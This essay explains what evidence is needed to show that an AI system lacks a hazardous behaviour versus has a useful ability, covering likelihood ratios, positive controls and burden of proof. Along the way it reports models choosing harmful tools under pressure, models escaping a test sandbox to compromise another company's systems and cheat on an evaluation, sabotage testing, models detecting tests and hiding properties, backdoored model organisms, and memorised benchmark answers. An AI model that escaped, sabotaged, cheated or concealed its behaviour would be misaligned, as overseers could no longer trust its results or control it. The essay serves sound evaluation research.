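# Showing that an AI system lacks a hazardous behaviour and showing that it has a useful ability: what evidence each claim needs

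## Why one success and many failures prove different things

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, governments and outside laboratories run evaluations mainly to show that a system has a useful ability, such as writing software, and to show that it lacks a hazardous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, or a hazardous habit, such as sabotaging its users' work. Evaluators often use the same method for both, setting tasks, scoring the outputs and reporting a number. But a score that is good evidence that a system has a useful ability can be nearly worthless as evidence that it lacks a hazardous ability or habit.

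Suppose a tester asks a language model for a program that sorts invoices by date. The model writes one, and it works when the tester runs it on fresh invoices. This shows that the model can write such a program, even if it fails on later attempts. Now the tester gives the same model a practice server with a security flaw and tells it to break in. The tester runs this exercise 500 times, and the model fails every time. These failures could mean that the model lacks the skill, but they would also occur if the tool for sending network commands was broken, a time limit cut every attempt short, or the model had the skill and declined to use it.

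"The model can break into this server" is a presence claim, which is true if the break-in happens under at least one set of conditions. "The model cannot break into this server" is an absence claim, which covers every set of conditions within its scope, including every instruction wording, tool, setting and number of attempts. One valid break-in therefore establishes the presence claim and refutes the absence claim. Five hundred failed attempts cover at most 500 sets of conditions, and closer to one if the tester used the same prompt and tools each time.

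The same rules of evidence apply to useful and hazardous abilities. Showing that a model can't do anybody's taxes is as hard as showing that it can't hack, and one successful hack is enough to show that it can. In practice, the two cases usually differ because sellers of a useful product want to say that it can do something, while people worried about a hazard want to hear that the model never does it.

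### Dijkstra's remark on testing

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this problem for ordinary programs in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ..." His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. In principle, someone could check that the circuit was correct by trying every pair, but there are 2^54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication the job would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore samples a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

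Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence was about mechanisms treated as black boxes, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. People often quote it as though nobody could ever show absence, but Dijkstra thought one could do so by reasoning about the mechanism's internal structure. *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing lecture, calls testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs and recommends developing a proof of correctness hand in hand with the program.

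Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests do establish whether a program works for the inputs they cover, and that a tester can try every input when the set is finite, though the set must also be small enough to run through. For example, the essay considers the claim that a function works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can check all of those dates, since there are only roughly 7.3 million.

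Neither testing every input nor writing a proof helps much with a language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible prompts of only ten tokens each. The model also usually picks its output partly at random, so one try per prompt wouldn't be enough. Nobody can yet write the kind of proof Dijkstra wanted for the open-ended behaviour of a large model, which arises from billions of learned numbers and not from a structure that a programmer laid out. Certainty over all inputs is therefore out of reach for now, but it is still an open question how much a failure to find the hazard should count.

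### How much a failed search counts

A failed search for a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is absent, so the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Before anyone runs the test, the probability that the hazard exists is a weighted average of its probability if the test finds something and its probability if the test finds nothing. If the first is above the average, the second must be below it. Anyone who would worry more if the test found something must therefore worry at least slightly less if it finds nothing.

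In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited the phrase to a colleague, Dugald Bell, during a quarrel over whether an ice sheet had carried foreign boulders into England. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He reasoned that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces all over the country, and that the few traces others cited were too sparse to take seriously. His argument is consistent with the phrase, because missing evidence counts more heavily against a claim the more likely it is that the evidence would have turned up if the claim were true.

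The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of a result if the hazard is present, divided by the probability of the same result if the hazard is absent:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hazard present) ÷ P(result | hazard absent)

The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1:1, that the model has the hazardous ability, and the test falsely reports the ability in 10% of cases where it is absent. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, the probability of finding nothing is 10% when the ability is present and 90% when it is absent. The ratio is 1/9, so the odds fall to 1:9 and the probability that the model has the ability falls to 10%. If the test detects the ability only 20% of the time, the ratio is 80/90 and the probability falls only to about 47%. Both testers would report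 "no hazard found", but the second would have learned almost nothing.

| Chance that the test finds a hazard that is there | Probability of the hazard after a failed search | Probability of the hazard after a find |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 47% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the test raises the alarm equally often with and without a hazard. The popular saying is exactly right in that case, but only because neither an alarm nor the lack of one is evidence about whether a hazard is present.

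The same arithmetic explains why one success can be such strong evidence. A tester who thinks that a model has broken into a server can check by reading the logs, looking for the stolen file and replaying the attack. If this checking cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, a find by the weak test, which detects only 20% of real hazards, now has a likelihood ratio of 200 and raises the probability of a hazard from 50% to 99.5%. A failed search by the same test lowers it to about 44%. A tester can therefore make a find nearly conclusive by examining it, but can only get stronger evidence from a failed search by improving the search.

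Repeating a failed test does less to rule out a hazard than it seems to. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the network tool was broken throughout. Then even a fully able model has at least a 5% chance of failing every trial, whether there are 500 or 5,000. If we ignore false alarms, the likelihood ratio for the hazard can't drop below 0.05 however many trials the tester runs. Starting from even odds, the probability of the hazard can't drop below about 5% unless someone checks the tool.

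The 50% starting point is only for convenience. Two people who disagree about how likely the hazard was before the test can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and so on the factor by which the test should change their odds. Their final estimates may still differ, which is one reason it matters who bears the burden of proof.

### Able but unwilling, willing but unable

A hazard in an AI system usually has at least two parts, capability and propensity. Capability is what the system can do when someone competently tries to get it to. Propensity is how often it does something in given circumstances without being pushed to. An autonomous break-in requires both, and a system can have one without the other.

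Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of ability, which they take from educational testing, the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

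P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is likely only when the tendency lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂, so the chance of success rises and then falls as the tendency increases. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system picks the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one picks the certain $10, even if both are good at arithmetic.

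A failed task doesn't show why the system failed, which matters for claims that an ability is absent. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester who took its low score as inability would be wrong, and someone who later removed its reluctance would find the skill intact. To measure propensities, Romero-Alvarado's team wrote questions easy enough that ability would not limit the score. Testing for capability requires the opposite precaution, which is to remove unwillingness. This is part of what testers call elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and computing budget to bring out what a system can do.

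There is also decent evidence for the reverse case, in which a model is willing but unable. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools for dangerous actions in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model's copying or spreading of itself). In each of 5,874 tasks, a model could reach the same end with a safe tool or a harmful one, and was explicitly warned against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers added pressure such as deadlines or scarce resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on their score for choosing the harmful tool. The models often made this choice although they could not have carried out the dangerous action unaided. I would not read 79% as a forecast of behaviour in ordinary use, because the test was made hard by design, with a safe tool that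 always failed. But a test of ability alone would have missed the models' willingness to choose the harmful tool.

A model that is unable to do something harmful stays that way until someone supplies the missing skill or tool, or trains a stronger model, but a small change can be enough to make an unwilling model do it. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocuous names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

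A capable system can also do harm even when it behaves well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended), because it may obediently help a malicious user. It can also be misaligned without being dangerous. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved both danger and misalignment. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. This single incident showed that the models were able to do these things and that they sometimes would. No number of uneventful evaluations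 beforehand could have shown as conclusively that they were unable to or never would.

### False alarms, missed hazards and positive controls

A test can give a false positive, where it detects something that isn't there, or a false negative, where it misses something that is. In a test for a useful ability, a false positive might come from a model that has memorised the answers to the test questions and can do nothing else, and the buyer will probably find this out within a week. In a test for a hazard, a false negative is the more serious error. It is also harder to notice, because the result looks the same whether the test missed a hazard or there was none to find.

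Testers can check whether the test would have found the ability or behaviour by running it on a positive control, which is a system they know has it. For the practice server, the control could be a human expert, or another model with a confirmed break-in of the same kind, working with the same tools and time limit. If the expert can't get in either, the 500 failures are mostly evidence about the server rather than the model being tested.

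Propensities are more difficult because researchers may not have a model with a confirmed tendency to, say, sabotage, but they can build one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", simplified AI systems that are deliberately given a flaw, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to study treatments. Some have a hidden backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and researchers check whether safety measures detect it.

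If a test caught 18 of 20 such planted backdoors, a tester would have some basis for the 90% in the table's first row. That basis is limited because planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that emerged in training. A failed control is more decisive than a passed one, because a test that misses a planted flaw can't be relied on to rule out a natural one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran into these difficulties when it tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) concedes that the tests might not catch a model with a propensity for sabotage, since the model might act only when highly confident of getting away with it. The institute also tried only a limited set of scenarios, and two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, could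 tell the tests from records of real use when prompted to do so. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

Any failure to find a hazard, including the 500 failed break-ins, is open to three doubts. The test may have been unable to find the hazard, because the tools didn't work or the attempt to draw the behaviour out was poor. There may have been too few trials, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 500 about 95% of the time. And the trials may have differed enough from real use that the model would behave differently there.

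## Wording the claim and deciding who must prove it

Whether the tools were good enough, or 500 trials were enough, depends on what the claim covers, and "the model is safe" is too vague to settle either question. The wording therefore has to come first. Then someone has to decide which side loses if the results are inconclusive, and how strong the results must be to count as conclusive.

### From "the model is safe" to a claim that a test could refute

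No test result can contradict "the model is safe", because whoever makes the claim can always reply that they didn't mean to rule out that particular bad outcome. Naming a behaviour largely solves this problem, since a break-in would refute "the model cannot break into computer networks". But that claim still covers everything from a practice server with a ten-year-old flaw to a bank's payment system. The developer could narrow it to "the model cannot take control of a small company's network on which all the software is up to date".

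The claim must also specify who is using the model, because a professional hacker can help it get past its mistakes, a novice mostly can't, and in an autonomous attack nobody is guiding it. The developer chooses a user with no security training who has a command line, free scanning software and the model with its safeguards switched on. A thief who copies the model can run it without safeguards, so theft needs a separate claim. A model that fails in ten minutes may succeed overnight, so the developer allows 24 hours and $1,000 of computing per attempt.

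The developer also replaces "cannot" with a maximum rate of 1 attempt in 1,000, because no finite number of trials can show that a rate is exactly zero. Finally, the developer adds a period of validity, because people keep finding better prompts and attaching new tools.

"The model is good at bookkeeping" needs the same repairs. The table shows both claims after rewriting.

| Part of the claim | Hazard: the model does this at most so often | Useful ability: the model does this at least so often |
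|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Takes control of a small company's fully updated network | Turns a folder of 200 invoices into a correct ledger |
| Actor | A user with no security training | A bookkeeper who types one sentence of instructions |
| Tools | Command line and free scanning software, safeguards on | A spreadsheet program |
| Effort | 24 hours and $1,000 of computing per attempt | Ten minutes per folder |
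| Rate | At most 1 attempt in 1,000 | At least 95 folders in 100 |
| Validity | This version, for six months, or until someone retrains it or adds a tool | This version |

The seller and the developer have promised different things. The seller of the bookkeeping model can pick the best prompt and tool, and only that combination has to work, since the customer can copy it. The developer's claim that the model lacks a hazardous behaviour has to hold for every prompt the untrained user might type and every use of the listed tools. Adding five more tools to choose from makes the seller's claim easier to prove, because any one of them will do, but makes the developer's harder, because the behaviour must be absent with all of them.

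The maximum rate also makes the hazard claim weaker than it may sound. A model that succeeds in exactly 1 attempt in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, so one break-in in 500 doesn't refute "at most 1 in 1,000", though it would refute the claim that the model "cannot" break in. The bookkeeping claim contains an absence claim too, because "at least 95 in 100" means that failures are no more common than 5 in 100. A buyer might accept one bad ledger in 20, but hardly anyone would accept one successful break-in in 20 attempts.

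A rate also needs a unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for its older model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts had produced such a response, so the resulting 1.2% is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from those numbers. Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the assumed attacker as well as the model.

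The thresholds that developers use specify some of these parts and omit others. Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or deploy them. This definition specifies an actor and a behaviour. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Neither definition gives a rate, a budget or an expiry date, and whether a model meets them depends heavily on how evaluators interpret "significantly"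 and "many".

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The party bringing the case normally bears the burden in both criminal and civil trials, but the standard differs. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing over a debt usually only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

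People normally presume that a system lacks a useful ability until somebody shows that it has it. A firm buying bookkeeping software, for example, expects the seller to show that it can keep books. If the demonstration is unconvincing, the seller loses the sale, which is tolerable because the firm can look again next month.

Early plans for testing dangerous abilities used the same presumption, but here it meant that a weak test helped the developer. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that major developers had adopted. Evaluators give a model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, and if the model succeeds, the developer takes an action such as withholding it. The implicit assumption is that a model that fails the tasks probably lacks the ability and is safe to release.

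In several later decisions, developers presumed that the hazard was present until they could rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some stand-in tasks for CBRN weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its behaviour was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied its ASL-3 protections anyway. These include filters that block help with biological weapons and stronger security against theft. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained the reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we want to bias towards caution". The burden of this uncertainty therefore fell on Anthropic, which had to build and run the protections, and on users whose harmless requests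 the filters blocked.

Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a proactive choice. But its policy requires the higher protections whenever it has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold, which seems to have been the case for Opus 4. Anthropic presumed the hazard for that threshold, but in the same decision it made an absence claim for the next one, concluding that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. It also kept the right to drop the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

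OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had switched on the safeguards nonetheless. The safeguards included refusals and a system that passes suspicious requests to experts. Again, the response to uncertainty burdened the developer and legitimate users, in this case mostly people with biology questions. OpenAI later described its model gpt-5-thinking in nearly the same words.

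OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) gives the coding model a "High" rating for cybersecurity because OpenAI could not rule out that it reached that level. The security firm Irregular had tested the model on a set of long attack scenarios, and the model completed none. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the rating as a conservative posture, given the model's strong results on shorter tasks. If the capability had been presumed absent, those failures would have supported a lower rating. Here they weren't enough to shift the burden of proof, so OpenAI and its users bore the consequences of the uncertainty.

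OpenAI acted on a presumption about GPT-6 Astra's hacking capability about three and a half weeks before it published proof. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capability, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. At that point OpenAI bore the burden of the uncertainty, because its own development was delayed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then made a presence claim. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than the previous model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In expert-led assessments it also built a complete attack that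 took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

After that, little doubt remained about the model's ability. One break-in can't strictly establish a claim about "many" systems, so the designation still took some judgement, but it now rested on successful attacks rather than on a failure to rule them out. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) pairs the "Critical" rating with strengthened protections. The case for release therefore changed from one absence claim, that the model couldn't do the harm, to another, that the safeguards would stop it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. Filters and monitoring back up those refusals. If all these safeguards together are not enough, most of the harm would fall on people outside OpenAI.

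In the other releases too, the developers assumed, when in doubt, that a model had the hazardous ability, but they released models despite doubts about whether the safeguards would hold. They adopted that assumption voluntarily, so they can also drop it. They also decided for themselves whether the models were safe enough to release. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that food and drug regulators don't let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety, and they want outsiders to help set the thresholds, with a margin for error.

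### How strong the evidence must be

"Rule out" has no number attached in any of these announcements. Kaur derives one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability, after the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing it is the better bet if

p × (cost of releasing an unsafe model) ≤ (1 − p) × (cost of needlessly delaying a safe one)

Write L for the first cost divided by the second. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of release gives

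p ÷ (1 − p) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds after the test that the model is unsafe. Those odds equal the odds before the test, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. So a clean result justifies release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O)

Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Then L = 100, O = 1 and the ratio must be 0.01 or less. A clean result with a ratio of 0.01 would bring the probability that the model is unsafe to just under 1%. The test from the previous section that caught 90% of hazards had a ratio of 1/9, about eleven times the limit. If there is a 5% chance that the network tool is broken, the ratio stays at 0.05 or above, so even a million failed break-ins wouldn't justify release until someone checks the tool.

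| Probability beforehand that the model is unsafe | Ratio needed if L = 10 | Ratio needed if L = 100 | Ratio needed if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no test needed | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |

The formula also determines who bears the burden of proof. Running no test is equivalent to getting a result with a ratio of 1, which leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. If L × O is 1 or less, releasing without a test is the better choice, so the burden falls on whoever wants to stop the release. If L × O is greater than 1, the developer bears it. With L = 100, the burden shifts to the developer once the prior probability of danger exceeds 1 in 101. For a hazard as bad as a biological weapon, L could be far above 100, so even a small probability of danger would put the burden on the developer.

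By the same reasoning, the claim about the bookkeeping model needs much weaker evidence. If a wasted purchase costs the firm twice as much as missing out on a good tool, and the firm starts from even odds, a successful trial justifies the purchase with a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of the ability. A single success that the firm has checked carefully can easily have a ratio of 200.

The formula is easy to calculate, but people will disagree about its inputs. A developer loses sales when it delays a release, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a developer that counts only its own costs will set L too low. People can dispute the prior odds in much the same way. The formula also covers only release and delay, but all the decisions above used a third option, release with extra safeguards. Needless safeguards usually cost less than needless delay, so when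 the decision is whether to leave them off, the denominator is smaller, L is larger, and a clean result has to be stronger evidence. This helps explain why a developer might keep protections on a model that it suspects doesn't need them.

### Whether anyone can discharge the burden

One objection is that this asks developers to prove a negative, which nobody can do, so a presumption of danger would last forever. Barnett and Thiergart favour strict regulation, but their analysis gives this objection some support. They say a model's failure on an evaluation shows that it lacks a dangerous ability only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, success at their stand-in tasks is necessary for success at the real harmful task, and they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for criminals misusing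 a model, but they don't see how anyone currently could for a model acting on its own, since it might find a route that no human had considered. They would still have regulators halt development where the justification is inadequate.

Wrongly presuming that a model has a hazardous ability also harms its users, because false alarms from its safeguards disrupt their work without any benefit. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including network defence, and sometimes tasks with no obvious connection to security.

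The complaint is right about unbounded claims, since no developer can show that no one will ever, by any means, get a model to help with an attack. But the difficulty comes from the claim's scope, not its negative wording. "The model refuses at least 999 of every 1,000 such requests" is worded positively but takes exactly as much work to support as "the model complies with at most 1 in 1,000". The claim's author can choose a narrower scope, and a claim about one version, one kind of user and the next six months leaves much less to search. For the standard of 0.01 above, Kaur calculates that 915 independent clean trials would suffice to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, though rarer harms need many more.

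Developers have lifted the presumption, or never imposed it, for particular models and thresholds. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below its CBRN threshold to go without ASL-3. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* puts GPT‑5.2‑Codex, the predecessor of the coding model with the precautionary rating, below "High" for cybersecurity. The presumption clearly isn't permanent, though outsiders may doubt that the evidence in these cases was strong enough. But a bounded claim expires, perhaps within months. In the March 2025 documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, quoted by Newman and colleagues, Google said it thought that revisions "in the next few months" might reach its critical level for cyberattacks.

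### What the law asks for and what tests can show

Few laws make any of this binding. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying general-purpose models, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six of these provisions are in binding law. Four of the six require someone to evaluate, and two of those four apply to the company that built the model: Article 55(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI. Overall, the most common arrangement is for the evaluated party to evaluate itself.

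Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models classed as posing "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their makers must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't set a maximum rate of harm or a level of confidence, so a maker could test diligently and still have weak evidence that a hazard is absent. Much of the detail is left to codes of practice, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes as the route to compliance until the European standards bodies finish their work.

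In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined whether anybody could check the claims made under 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they compared the access to a model that its accepted evidence relies on with the access that independent evaluators normally get, which is mostly the ability to send prompts and read outputs. They call the difference the "audit gap". They rated 16 of the 21 amber, including Article 55, meaning that outsiders could check the claims only in part or under special access arrangements. They rated three red, including California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, under which developers report on catastrophic risks themselves. Only Singapore's testing framework was partly green, because it is mostly limited to claims that tests can support, such as bias within stated limits.

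These colours are rough, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. Their argument about evidence is stronger than their ratings. They argue that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, because a model that hides such a property during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. If the hiding is perfect, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even a 3% chance that an unsafe model would hide the property throughout the tests would, like the broken tool, make the regulator's 0.01 unattainable.

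Their table of claim types leaves out the absence of an ability, which is the case that matters most for the precautionary ratings. They say behavioural tests can often support claims about narrow limits on ability but can't support claims about limits on catastrophic ability. This is probably about right, although where the line falls depends on whether the model might be holding back and on how much harm a mistake would do.

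Seth and Sankarapu argue that the use of tests and probabilities in aviation and medicine doesn't show that they are enough for AI, because engineers know far more about how aircraft fail and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. They would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property like deception from the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of others. A clean reading on a single response therefore has a likelihood ratio between roughly 0.05 and 0.01, so even the best case only just about meets the standard for L = 100 at even odds. Running probes also requires access to the model's internals, which current rules don't give evaluators.

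Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that a probe might work reliably and still miss the part of the model that matters. They say that if internal evidence can't be made reliable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development instead. Both responses take account of the limits of the evidence, but they affect different people. A narrower claim leaves the public exposed to the remaining risk unless the rules also restrict what the developer may release, while a halt burdens the developer and everyone who would have used the model.

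## Showing that a useful ability is present

The seller of the bookkeeping model has an easier task than a developer who must rule out a hazard, but the seller still has to produce a real success. Suppose the seller shows a video in which the model turns 200 invoices into a correct ledger. The seller may have recorded 40 failed attempts first, chosen invoices the model had seen in training, or had an accountant correct the totals off camera. The failed attempts don't affect the claim that the model can do the job, but the familiar invoices or the accountant's corrections could mean that it lacks the ability.

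### From a demonstration to an established ability

The seller should first write down what counts as a success, for example that every invoice appears exactly once and every total is right to the penny. Otherwise the seller may be tempted to decide afterwards that three wrong totals are close enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define in advance what they are measuring and to measure its components separately. If the invoices are handwritten, for instance, a bad ledger may result from poor reading rather than poor bookkeeping.

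The definition also limits what a success can show. Under the framework in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), evaluators first decide whether a claim is about a criterion (roughly, a specific outcome) or a construct (a more abstract quality). A correct ledger is direct evidence that a model can prepare ledgers, but the claim that it is good at accounting needs a further argument. CSIS describes a hazardous example, a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone. This showed that the model helped them write protocols, but it didn't show that they could produce the virus.

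Next, the seller needs invoices that the model has never seen. The simplest method is to write new ones and keep them private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a similar programme in July 2026, which tests models on data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

The seller may then try as many prompts and tools as it likes on practice invoices, but it should keep the test invoices for the end. Suppose it tries 100 prompts on the same 20 folders, and each prompt has a 50% chance of producing a correct ledger for any folder. If the results are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one prompt gets 15 or more folders right. The seller could then advertise 75% accuracy for a model that is only 50% accurate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how it guards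 against this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose the tools and fix spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

After the run, somebody has to check that the successes are real. At METR, software and staff search the records for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the scores. An outsider should also be able to repeat the result, so the seller has to disclose the prompt, tools and budget that produced it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports tests of coding models in one uniform setup instead of each developer's own. That makes comparisons fairer, but results change with tools and budget, so a model's failure there wouldn't refute a success that its developer had verified in another setup.

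Once someone has verified that a system succeeded at a task, later failures lower its estimated success rate but don't disprove that it can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a demonstrated capability as a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. In an example from CSIS, researchers used AI models in August 2026 to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 produced viable viruses. The hundreds of failed designs don't cast doubt on the 16 that worked.

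Failures can, however, cast doubt on the original success. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves a task half the time, and ten careful attempts to reproduce this all fail. A model with a 50% success rate would fail all ten attempts only about one time in 1,000, so the report is probably wrong or the setup differs in some important way. If the developer had claimed only one success in 100 attempts, ten failures would be unsurprising, because they would happen about 90% of the time.

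### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A model can pass a test without having the ability if it saw the answers in training, and it can fail despite having the ability if the scoring is wrong. OpenAI found both flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real bug that was reported and fixed in a public software project. The model sees the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see.

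After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws that made correct solutions fail or left even a capable programmer with little chance of passing.

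Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. A programmer who fixed the fault but called the function something else would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't requested in the instructions.

OpenAI audited only problems that had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

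Some models were passing problems that they should have found nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these, worth 6.2 percentage points on the full benchmark. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some problems. These results show that a pass was no longer reliable evidence of ability. They don't show how many points each model gained from exposure, because a model that can recall an answer may not have used it during the test.

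Overly strict tests lower scores, and exposure to the answers raises them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A strict test can even help a model that has memorized the required function name, because competing models fail.

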